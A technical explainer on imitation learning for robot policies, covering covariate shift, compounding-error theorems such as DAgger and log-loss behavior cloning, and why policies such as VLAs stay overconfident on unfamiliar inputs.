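# Covariate shift and overconfidence in imitation learning: why policies act with unwarranted confidence on unfamiliar inputs

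## Imitation policies and what it means for one to be confident

Imitation learning trains a system to act by copying the recorded behavior of a demonstrator, called the expert. The result is a policy, a learned rule that turns an observation, such as a camera image, into an action. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) took a robot policy that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket and deleted the bottle from the simulated scene. The arm still reached for the bottle's usual spot and grasped at empty air.

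The scene was out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike anything in the policy's training data, but the policy acted as if it were familiar. Both problems depend on how such policies learn and what they output.

### Learning by copying

The plainest form of imitation learning is behavior cloning, which treats the problem as ordinary supervised learning. In the textbook account of Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, a person steers the robot by remote control while a computer records each situation together with the action the person chose. Training then pools all the recordings into $M$ separate pairs of situation $s_j$ and action $a_j$, and looks for the policy parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss:

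$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the policy's output and $\ell$ measures its distance from the expert's action. For a continuous action, $\ell$ is usually squared error. If the expert turned the wheel 10 degrees and the policy predicts 7, the loss is 9. For a policy that outputs probabilities, $\ell$ is usually the negative log-likelihood, $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$. If the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives that action a probability of 0.1, the loss is about 2.3.

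The loss averages only over situations the expert met, so it doesn't directly constrain what the policy does in other situations. It also compares only the policy's actions with the expert's, and doesn't measure whether the bottle ended up in the basket. *CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) describes this gap as a training mismatch.

After training, the policy runs in a loop. It takes in an observation and outputs an action, which changes the world and therefore the next observation. One complete run is called a rollout. In training, a bad prediction adds a little to the loss but doesn't affect the next example, whereas in a rollout it changes what the policy observes next.

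### What a policy puts out

The simplest policies output only a single action. A Gaussian policy outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each action. Santana notes that the designer may fix the standard deviation in advance, in which case it doesn't depend on the input and can't show how uncertain the policy is about it.

Token policies divide each dimension of movement into bins and output a probability for every bin, much as a language model does for each possible next word. OpenVLA, an open-source robot model, produces seven tokens per action, six for moving the hand and one for the gripper.

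The diffusion policy that Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Diffusion Policy* starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until a sequence of actions is left. Flow policies also start from noise, but follow a learned velocity field to an action. Both kinds of policy can produce different actions from different starting noise, so the output is a sample with no probability attached.

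The extra machinery exists because there is often more than one right action. In an example from Chi and colleagues, a robot pushing a T-shaped block can go around it from the left or the right. Their policy learned both routes and kept to one within each rollout. A policy that outputs a single action has trouble here. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Physical AI* that squared error pulls the prediction toward the mean of the demonstrations, and the mean of the left and right routes goes straight into the block.

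A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, built on a model pretrained on images and text. VLAs differ in how they produce actions. OpenVLA outputs them as tokens, while others, such as π0, generate them with a flow model at the end. Many VLAs also predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, and execute some or all of it before taking the next observation. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies SmolVLA, a compact VLA that generates 50 actions at a time. The more of a chunk the robot executes, the older the observation behind its later movements. If a bottle slips early in a long chunk, the arm may carry on smoothly for a while only because the policy has not yet received a new image.

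### Two routes to unfamiliar inputs

The problem is nearly as old as neural-network driving. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, trained a small network to steer a van using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. After training on 1,200 simulated road images, the network could drive the van at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus. Pomerleau wanted to train the next version on real footage of a human driver and foresaw two difficulties. The network would do badly in conditions the footage left out, and examples of accurate driving alone would not teach it to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

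A policy can reach an unfamiliar input in two ways. Its own errors can take it somewhere the expert never went, even though the world has not changed. Those errors can then lead to more errors, which is called compounding error. The world can also differ from the demonstrations before the policy acts, as when a bottle is missing. Both cases are called covariate shift, which means that the inputs in use differ from those in training while the right action for any given input stays the same. The two can also combine. A table slightly lower than usual can cause a missed grasp, which leaves the arm in a position that no demonstrator visited.

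They call for different data, though. A good driver keeps to the center of the road and so never demonstrates a recovery. In the follow-up *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau therefore used software to shift each camera image sideways, making 14 extra views, each with a corrected steering direction. These views supply the missing recoveries, but not the kinds of road that the driver never took.

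A third paper, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, describes a trained network steering along a single-lane path that eventually became a two-lane street. The network steered accurately on images like those in training, but it gave wrong steering directions at a fork and on the two-lane road, neither of which it had met in training. Pomerleau wanted a network that would also indicate how likely each of its responses was to be correct.

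### Three senses of "confident"

That indication is what most people would mean by a policy's confidence. In practice the word covers three other things, all easier to observe.

A policy's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to its action. For a token policy, Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, average the probabilities of the chosen tokens across the dimensions of movement. Confidence can also mean agreement among sampled actions, measured by drawing several actions for the same observation and checking how close together they are. Judging by the comparison in *VLAConf* (2026), which proposes estimating confidence from a model's internal features instead, existing methods rely on these two senses. In the third, behavioral sense, a policy is confident if it carries on without pausing, retrying or calling for help. The robot reaching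 for the missing bottle was confident in this sense.

The three can differ at a single moment. Suppose an arm has just missed its grasp on a bottle and is moving its empty gripper toward the basket, and its token policy spreads the probability for the sideways movement evenly over five neighboring bins. The top probability is only 0.2, which looks like serious doubt. But twenty sampled actions would all land within a few millimeters of one another, which looks like near-certainty. The arm moves steadily, yet it has no chance of success unless the policy goes back for the bottle.

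Real policies show something close to this. Zollo and Zemel tracked OpenVLA's token probabilities through simulated household tasks and compared successful rollouts with failed ones. The gap in average confidence tended to be widest about halfway through and closed again near the end. Their explanation is that a policy can assign high probability to its next movement even when an earlier failure has made the task impossible. This probability describes only the next action, which may be entirely predictable.

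A policy is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its real chance of success warrants. In the behavioral sense, this is a fairly loose judgment that the arm should have stopped and did not. In the other two senses, calling a policy overconfident means treating a number as a forecast of success, although nobody trained the policy to produce one. Zollo and Zemel state explicitly that token probability is a proxy whose link to success has to be tested.

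### Missing knowledge and real choice

Low confidence is ambiguous too. At a fork in the road where either turn is good, the training drives might include fifty left turns and fifty right turns. A policy that gives each turn a probability of 0.5 has learned the data correctly, and another thousand drives would leave it at 0.5. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real variety or noise in the demonstrations. A gravel road that appears in none of the drives is a different case. Any driver would know what to do there, but the training data don't determine what the policy should do, and adding a few drives on gravel would fix that. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of relevant training data, so more of that data reduces it.

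Which of the two categories a fork belongs to depends on the demonstrations. Pomerleau's network was never trained on forks, so a fork was an unfamiliar input, like the gravel road.

The distinction matters because a policy has reason to stop when its input is unfamiliar, but not when it is merely choosing between familiar options. A car's owner would want it to stop on an unknown surface, but would be annoyed if it stopped at every familiar fork to ask which way to go. The spread of a policy's output directly measures, at best, only the uncertainty over familiar options. The output should split in two at the familiar fork, but on an unfamiliar gravel road it may either split or form a single sharp peak at the wrong action.

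Keller and colleagues explain that a flexible model could fit the same demonstrations with many different functions, and that epistemic uncertainty is mostly uncertainty about which of them is right. A single trained network is only one of those functions. Its probabilities may be lower on unfamiliar inputs, but nothing in its design ensures this. Keller and colleagues add that flow-based VLAs do not provide an estimate of epistemic uncertainty by themselves.

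Close agreement among a policy's samples does not show that only one action is right, let alone that the action will work. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes a case in which a robot could pick up an object by any of four grasps. Ten samples from one policy covered three of the grasps. Ten samples from another policy, trained on differently constructed data and placed in the same state, all used the same grasp.

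### Scoring confidence against outcomes

Researchers check a confidence score by running many rollouts and comparing the scores with what happened. They ask two different things of it.

The first is calibration, the match between stated confidence and observed success rate. If a policy reports 80% confidence on a hundred rollouts, about eighty of them should succeed. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ rollouts by confidence into bins $B_m$ and averages the gap between success rate and mean confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

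$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{success}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Suppose a policy's confidence is 0.9 on fifty rollouts, of which thirty succeed, and 0.6 on another fifty, of which twenty-five succeed. The gaps between confidence and success rate are 0.3 and 0.1, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. The policy is overconfident in both groups, but the ECE does not show this because it averages the absolute values of the gaps.

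The second is ranking. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random failure gets a higher risk score than a random success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose two failed rollouts have risk scores of 0.7 and 0.4, and three successful ones have 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a failure and a success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

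A policy can score well on ECE and poorly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it succeeds 60% of the time and reports 0.6 before every rollout, its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5 because its confidence is the same for successes and failures. If it reports 0.99 before every success and 0.98 before every failure, its AUROC is 1, even though its confidence is far too high on the rollouts that fail. The second policy is more useful for deciding when to stop a robot, provided the threshold is set between 0.98 and 0.99.

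Godwin applied the ranking test to OpenVLA's own token probabilities on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. The policy succeeded from 58 of 100 held-out starting configurations. The risk score came from the least confident of the seven action dimensions, averaged over the rollout so far, and Godwin checked it at steps 130 and 260. The mean AUROC was 0.4485. With only 42 failures, the shortfall from 0.5 is too small to read much into, but the raw probabilities ranked failures no better than chance on these tasks. Recalibrating that score could not have helped, because rescaling that preserves the order of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged.

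## How small errors carry a policy away from its training data

A policy that matches its expert almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations can still fail when it runs on its own. The severity of the failure depends on what happens after a mistake. Published theorems range from no growth in error as the task gets longer to exponential growth. They all concern drift caused by the policy's own errors, not by changes in the world.

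### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the performance gap between a cloned policy and the expert can grow with the square of the number of steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the theorem compactly.

A task has $T$ steps, where $T$ is called the horizon. Each step receives a penalty from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). The policy's error rate, $\epsilon$, is the probability that it picks a different action from the expert in states the expert visits, averaged over the $T$ steps.

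Until the policy makes a mistake, it visits the same states as the expert. The chance that its first mistake comes at step $t$ is therefore at most $\epsilon_t$, its error rate on the states the expert reaches at that step. After the mistake it may be somewhere no demonstration covers. In the worst case it pays the full cost of 1 at that step and at every later one, $T-t+1$ steps in all. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

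$$\text{extra cost} \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t\,(T-t+1) \;\le\; T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\epsilon_t \;=\; T^2\epsilon$$

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, it would be 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps raises these numbers to 40 and 0.2.

Real growth can come close to this. When mistakes are equally likely at every step, the typical first mistake comes about halfway through, which cuts the bound to about 5. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen that nearly reaches that figure. A model learns to predict each symbol in a sequence from the correct previous symbol, but in use it has only its own last prediction to go on. The expected number of mistakes over $T$ symbols is

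$$\frac{T}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{T+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac{1}{2}$$

which comes to 4.7 for the same error rate and length.

The theorem needs few assumptions. The cost per step must be bounded, and $\epsilon$ is the true error rate on the expert's states, which may be higher than the error on the training set. Any disagreement with the expert, however slight, counts as a full mistake. The theorem makes no assumption about how hard mistakes are to undo, so its bound covers the worst case. A policy that drifts away from the expert's states but soon returns will have a total cost far below $T^2\epsilon$.

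### DAgger: labeling the learner's own states

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help. Ross and colleagues trained a simple linear policy to steer a kart in a video game where the kart can fall off the track. Plain behavior cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed no recoveries. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the data had no examples of Mario standing next to one.

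Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits, including the bad ones.
3. Have the expert label each of those states with the action the expert would have taken there.
4. Add the labeled states to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the procedure returns the policy that did best in validation. In the kart game, each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 labeled images. After 5 rounds the policy almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

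The cost can now grow in proportion to $T$ because $\epsilon$ has changed its meaning. It is the error rate on the states that the learner itself visits, so there is no hidden second error rate for unfamiliar states. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the learner is then at most

$$u\,T\,\epsilon$$

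If the expert can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, the earlier numbers give an extra cost of 0.5 instead of 10. If a wrong action knocks the bottle off the table and nobody can pick it up, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$. DAgger therefore helps most in tasks where recovery is possible but the demonstrations don't show it.

The guarantee also depends on the learner being able to fit the pooled data well, and the number of rounds required grows at least roughly in proportion to $T$. The expert has to remain available throughout and judge situations that the learner's actions produce. A human expert may have to give steering corrections to a car that does not respond to them. Variants in which the learner chooses when to ask the expert reduce this work.

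DAgger also counts every disagreement with the expert equally, however serious its consequences. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of a road beside a cliff. A policy that drives straight over the edge can score well, because after that the expert would also go straight. Their alternative, AggreVaTe, interrupts the learner at a random moment, tries an action, lets the expert finish the task, and trains on the resulting cost. But if the expert can handle a narrow cliff road that no available policy can, the expert's low costs will make that road look attractive, and the learner may take it and fall.

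### When the horizon drops out

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the standard argument for interactive methods. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that ordinary behavior cloning can do much better than this bound if it uses log loss, the negative log-likelihood that token policies already minimize.

The improvement comes from measuring the share of rollouts that contain any mistake, instead of the share of steps that are mistakes. Over 100 steps, an error rate of 0.001 per step means an average of 0.1 disagreements per demonstration. A policy could have that error rate by making one mistake in every tenth rollout, or by going wrong at all 100 steps of one rollout in a thousand. If each step is worth at most one point of reward, the first policy could lose up to 10 points per rollout on average, while the second would lose at most 0.1.

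This share is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting, because the two visit the same states until they first disagree. The proof can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without the extra factor of $T$. Log loss suits this argument because its sum over a demonstration equals the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the expert's whole sequence of actions, so minimizing it fits whole demonstrations at once.

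For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the resulting guarantee is

$$\text{lost reward} \;\le\; \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward a rollout can earn, $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon $T$ does not appear in the bound, so with a million candidates, a reward of 1 for finishing the task, 10,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the policy loses at most 0.014 of the reward, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R$ equals $T$ and the loss grows linearly with $T$, as it does for DAgger in the best case.

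This result requires one of the candidate policies to be exactly the expert's. The policy must also share its parameters across time steps, as neural policies nearly always do, because otherwise the number of candidates grows with the horizon. If the expert acts partly at random, the loss shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, and with a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with $T^2$.

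Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method can improve on log-loss cloning across all policy classes. They allow that DAgger could help when no candidate policy matches the expert. They also varied the horizon in two simulated tasks, a two-legged walker and the Atari game *BeamRider*. The gap to the expert did not grow with the horizon in either task, and it shrank slightly in *BeamRider*.

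### Exponential growth with continuous actions

The worst case is much worse when actions are continuous, as they mostly are in robotics. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed tasks on which a learner can achieve a small error on the expert's data, but its error over a rollout of $T$ steps is larger by a factor of at least about $1.05^T$, up to a ceiling.

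The result covers "simple" policies, which respond smoothly to the state, have no memory, and add only noise whose distribution is the same in every state. One example is a Gaussian policy with a fixed standard deviation. The systems in these tasks are stable, meaning that the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody acts and when the expert does. The result holds for any method that learns only from the demonstrations.

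The proof rests on two systems that produce identical demonstrations but call for opposite corrections. Setting the one free parameter in the construction to 0.4 gives a concrete pair. The state has two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the policy can push each of them, by $u$ and $v$. One step of each system is

$$\text{System A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u,\qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{System B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u,\qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

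Both systems settle back to zero when left alone. In the demonstrations, $x$ is always zero, and both experts choose $u = -0.6y$ and $v = 0$, which keeps $x$ at zero. The demonstrations are the same for both systems, so no learner can tell from them which system it is in.

Suppose a small error moves $x$ off zero. A smooth policy that has copied the demonstrations will respond with roughly $u = -0.6y + ax$, where the data do not determine the number $a$. The terms in $y$ cancel, leaving $x' = (1.4 + a)x$ in system A and $x' = (-0.9 + a)x$ in system B. For the error to shrink, $a$ must lie between $-2.4$ and $-0.4$ in system A, and between $-0.1$ and $1.9$ in system B. No value satisfies both conditions, and even the best compromise, $a = -0.25$, makes the error grow by 15% a step in either system.

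An error that grows by 10% at each step is about 117 times larger after 50 steps, so an error of 1 millimeter becomes nearly 12 centimeters. At 15% growth, the same 1-millimeter error becomes more than a meter.

A policy that did nothing would be safe here, since both systems are stable, but it would fail to copy what the expert did with $y$. Copying that behavior removes the natural pull back toward zero in system A. The full construction supplies the initial error by starting some demonstrations in a separate region, where the expert's action follows a curve that the learner can only approximate. After one step from there, the expert lands exactly on $x = 0$, while the learner lands slightly to one side.

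Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a task of this kind. As training went on, the cloned policy's validation loss fell while its cost in rollouts rose. Random actions outperformed every learned policy in the comparison because the stable system damped their effects. For systems unstable on their own, another theorem gives growth of $2^T$, again up to a ceiling, whatever kind of policy the learner produces.

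### Why the results do not conflict

The bounds of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues depend on how often the learner's action exactly matches the expert's. A learner choosing among a few buttons can match nearly always, but one predicting a steering angle almost never does. If the expert turns the wheel 10 degrees and the policy predicts 10.001, that counts as a mistake. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner can bring its average distance from a smooth expert down to $1/n$ while its rate of exact matches stays at zero. An error rate of 1 makes the quadratic bound $T^2$, which still holds but is uninformative because the cost cannot exceed $T$ anyway.

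Dividing each movement into bins, as token policies such as OpenVLA do, makes exact matches possible again. It also introduces a rounding error, which can itself grow exponentially.

An exponential lower bound shows that some harmless-looking tasks are very hard, but not how common they are. The simulated walker has continuous actions, yet its cost did not grow with the horizon. Whether the learner can represent the expert's policy may be a better guide to practice. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that behavior cloning depended strongly on the horizon, and DAgger less so, in experiments where the learner could not match the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues had found little dependence in similar tasks where it could. The comparison suggests that errors compound more because of this mismatch than because of too few demonstrations. A robot that copies a person from camera images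 is likely to have this mismatch, because the person sees and feels things that the cameras do not record.

### Chunks, diffusion and spread-out data

The exponential result for stable systems depends on a simple policy and narrow data, and common practice in robot learning departs from both conditions.

Executing actions in chunks weakens the feedback between error and response, because the policy does not react to $x$ during a chunk. In a stable system like A or B, the error therefore shrinks on its own until the next observation. On the benchmark of Simchowitz and colleagues, diffusion policies that executed chunks avoided exponential error growth.

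A more common explanation for the benefit of action chunking, given in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that deciding only once every $k$ steps shortens the policy's effective horizon. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) casts doubt on that explanation and attributes the benefit to predicting actions from past states. A policy that decides at every step, but from a delayed observation, gets exactly the same reduction in compounding error even though its horizon is no shorter.

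Both accounts leave open whether real tasks are stable enough for errors to fade. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tracked errors from individual states while the policy executed a chunk of actions and while it replanned. Clearly stable states were uncommon, and errors commonly grew where their growth rate could be determined. Designers therefore can't rely on chunks to damp errors.

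Diffusion policies can avoid the theorem's conclusion because their randomness may depend on the state. Suppose a policy in the example tossed a coin at every step to choose between $a = -1.4$ and $a = 0.9$. The first choice cancels the error, and the second multiplies its size by 2.3. After ten steps, the error would remain in only 1 rollout in 1,024, but it would be about 4,100 times larger in that rollout. Averaging the two choices would lose the benefit, as would adding the same noise in every state. Simchowitz and colleagues offer this strategy as proof that a policy can avoid the theorem's conclusion. A policy would not learn the strategy from demonstrations with $x = 0$, so it can't fully explain why their diffusion policy did better than plain cloning.

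The most direct remedy is training data that covers a wider range of states. A few demonstrations that began with $x$ slightly off zero would show whether the expert responds with $-1.4x$ or $0.9x$. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert's states are spread widely enough, and the expert steers back from disturbances, plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth even in systems that are unstable on their own. Pomerleau's sideways-shifted road images served the same purpose, as does DART, which disturbs the expert during demonstrations and records the corrections.

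The robot's controller settings also affect how a policy's errors lead to failure. Many policies output a target position, and a low-level controller moves the joints toward it. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analyzes how that controller passes on the policy's errors. A soft, heavily damped controller gives the tightest bound on failure, and a stiff, lightly damped one gives the loosest. Two setups with the same validation loss can therefore fail at different rates, and a setup with a lower loss can fail more often.

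### Changing the training objective

Where new data is hard to get, a designer can change what the training rewards. Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues (2024), in *Stable-BC*, add a penalty that favors policies whose motion returns to the demonstrations. They approximate the gap $z$ between the current state and a demonstrated one by a linear system, $\dot z = Az$, where $A$ depends on the policy. The gap closes if every eigenvalue $\sigma_i$ of $A$ has a negative real part, so the training loss penalizes the positive ones:

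$$\sum_{\text{data}} \Big[\,\|u-\pi(x,y)\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i \max\big(0,\,\mathrm{Re}\,\sigma_i\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the robot's state, $y$ that of its surroundings, $u$ the expert's action and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. The method needs a model of how the robot itself moves, which gives it an advantage over the learner in the exponential theorem, who doesn't know whether it is in system A or system B. When the surroundings are unpredictable, a modified version also penalizes the robot for reacting strongly to them. Stability can conflict with doing the task, since a robot that doesn't react to the puck is very stable but can't play air hockey.

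Ten people each taught a robot arm to hit a puck repeatedly against the far side of an air hockey table. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of data, Stable-BC made more successful hits in a row than plain behavior cloning. With all ten people's data pooled, 1,200 seconds in total, the two did about equally well. Stable-BC's penalty made up for scarce data here, but this was a small task with a two-dimensional action, much simpler than what a VLA does from camera images.

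*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes DrilDICE, a method for demonstrations that show correct actions but cover the states in the wrong proportions, as when a camera records more often in one room than in another. DrilDICE gives more weight to states where the policy currently copies badly. It considers only weightings that match how often some policy could visit each state, and it discourages weightings far from the data. Without these limits, training could concentrate on a few extreme states.

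In a small grid world of four rooms, Seo and colleagues raised one room's share of the data from 8.9% to 40%. On a scale where the expert scores 100, plain cloning averaged 88.5 and reweighting with DrilDICE averaged 95.0, while in the worst quarter of episodes they scored 55.3 and 80.2. In simulated locomotion tasks with data drawn unevenly over time, DrilDICE had the best average in 11 of 12 settings, but for one simulated runner whose data came mostly from late in each run, it only raised the score from 2.4 to 5.7. Reweighting can correct an imbalance in the data but can't do much about situations the data barely contain.

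### Error without a signal

These theorems don't address whether a policy's output shows that it has drifted. Two token policies could both have an error rate of 0.001 on the expert's states, but after a first mistake, one might give its next action a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.2. The quadratic bound is the same for both. The log-loss guarantee limits how often a policy departs from the expert but doesn't constrain the probabilities it assigns afterward.

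In the two-system example, the policy outputs $-0.6y + ax$ whether $x$ is a millimeter or a meter. The action grows with the error, but it is still a single number, and repeated queries at the same state would return the same number.

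## Why a fitted policy stays confident where it has no data

The loss measures a policy's error only on the demonstrations, so the policy's behavior on other inputs depends on the network's architecture and on how training adjusts the weights. The consequences differ by output type.

### Token probabilities

Take a policy that chooses between reaching left and reaching right. Its only input is $x$, the position of a cup relative to the middle of the table. The network outputs a logit, a raw score that can take any value, and a fixed function turns the logit into a probability. If training settles on a logit of $2x$, the probability of reaching right is

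$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}$$

This is 0.88 at $x=1$, near the edge of the demonstrations, and 0.99995 at $x=5$, far beyond all of them. No demonstration supports the second number, which is high only because the line fitted to the demonstrations continues past them.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a very common class of networks behaves this way. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, passes positive numbers on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made of such units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which moves it outward in a straight line. After a finite number of border crossings,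 it enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of action $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k\cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ no longer change. The action with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls steadily ahead of the rest, and its probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two actions share the same $v_k$ within a region. Hein and colleagues consider such a coincidence hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

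Recalibration doesn't remove the effect. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method, divides every logit by the same constant. In the cup example, if the logits are divided by 2, the probability still reaches 0.99995, but at $x=10$ instead of $x=5$.

In a radial basis function network, by contrast, each logit is a sum of bumps that are centered on the training examples and fade with distance. Hein and colleagues also proved that far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal. Certainty far from the data therefore comes from how ReLU networks extrapolate, not simply from having a finite dataset.

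The theorem has limited application to real robots because it requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values stay between 0 and 1, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not directly apply to images. Joint angles have limits too. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) adds that layer normalization, which rescales a network's internal values separately for each input, keeps the logits within bounds, so the probability can't get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization, which rescales them using statistics from the training data, gives no such protection. Most VLAs use transformers, which normally include layer normalization or something close to it, so the theorem in its strict form doesn't cover them. But the bound on the logits may still be high enough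 to allow near-certainty, since a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for a probability of 0.99995.

Both groups propose training classifiers on inputs from outside the task. Hein and colleagues trained theirs to assign equal probability to every class on images of noise, which also lowered their confidence on photographs from unrelated datasets. Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its logit grows with the square of the network's internal values, so it eventually exceeds all the others. For a policy, the extra class would be an action that no demonstrator performed.

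### Single actions and learned variances

A policy trained with squared error outputs a single movement and has no way to express doubt. A Gaussian policy that learns its standard deviation looks more promising. Apart from constants, its loss for a demonstrated action $a$ is

$$\ln \sigma^2 + \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the network's outputs for that observation. The best value of $\sigma^2$ is the average squared distance between $\mu$ and the actions demonstrated there. If demonstrators approached a cup at heights that typically differed by 2 centimeters from their average, $\sigma$ will be about 2 centimeters. This describes the demonstrators correctly, but it is aleatoric uncertainty. If they all did nearly the same thing, $\sigma$ will be small. At observations without demonstrations the loss has no term at all, so the network's $\sigma$ is as much an extrapolation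 as its $\mu$.

Pignat and Calinon (2019), in *Bayesian Gaussian Mixture Model for Robotic Policy Imitation*, compare two ways of fitting the same kind of model to a few demonstrated paths across a plane. The ordinary fit settles on one best set of parameters. Its uncertainty reflects only how much the demonstrations varied, so it can be low in an empty corner of the plane. The Bayesian fit averages over all the parameter values that the data leave plausible, and its uncertainty is low only near the paths. For a model with a single Gaussian component, the averaging multiplies the variance by

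$$\frac{\nu + d^2}{\nu + m}$$

where $d$ is the distance from the center of the data in standard deviations, $m$ is the number of input dimensions, and $\nu$ grows with the number of data points. With $\nu = 10$, moving from the center to $d = 10$ makes the variance 11 times larger.

With $\nu = 1{,}000$, the same move adds only 10%. A thousand points leave little doubt about a linear trend, and the formula assumes that the trend continues. Even a Bayesian policy's uncertainty therefore covers only what its model does not already assume. Pignat and Calinon also describe a version whose predictions return to a broad, preset distribution far from the data. They used the estimated uncertainty to blend the imitation policy with a second controller on a robot arm, giving more weight to whichever had the lower uncertainty. Full averaging over parameters takes a lot of computation for large neural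 networks, so the usual substitute is an ensemble, a set of separately trained copies of the network.

### The drift toward an average answer

Networks do not always become more confident as their inputs become stranger. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions often move toward a constant, and that this constant is close to the best guess a network could make without looking at its input:

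$$c^* = \arg\min_c \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(c, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ are the training labels and $\ell$ is the loss. For a classifier trained with log loss, the best constant guess is the share of each label in the training set. For squared error it is the average label, and for a Gaussian output it is the mean and variance of all the labels.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets, including product reviews and photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions. They tested the networks on shifted versions of this data, such as blurred faces, sketches in place of photographs, and lesions from patients in other countries. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training set. The classifier's score ranged from 0.5, when it couldn't tell the two sets apart, to 1, when it separated them perfectly. The higher the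 score, the closer the networks' predictions came to the constant guess. This trend was fairly consistent across three loss functions and in both convolutional networks and a transformer.

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a network's features, the values it computes between input and output, shrink when the input is unfamiliar. Training tunes each layer's weights to the few directions in which the features of training inputs vary. Features of unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so each layer passes on less of the signal. By the last layers, the output depends mainly on the biases, constants that the network adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues measured this shrinkage in networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs, and found that the accumulated biases alone produced something close to the constant guess.

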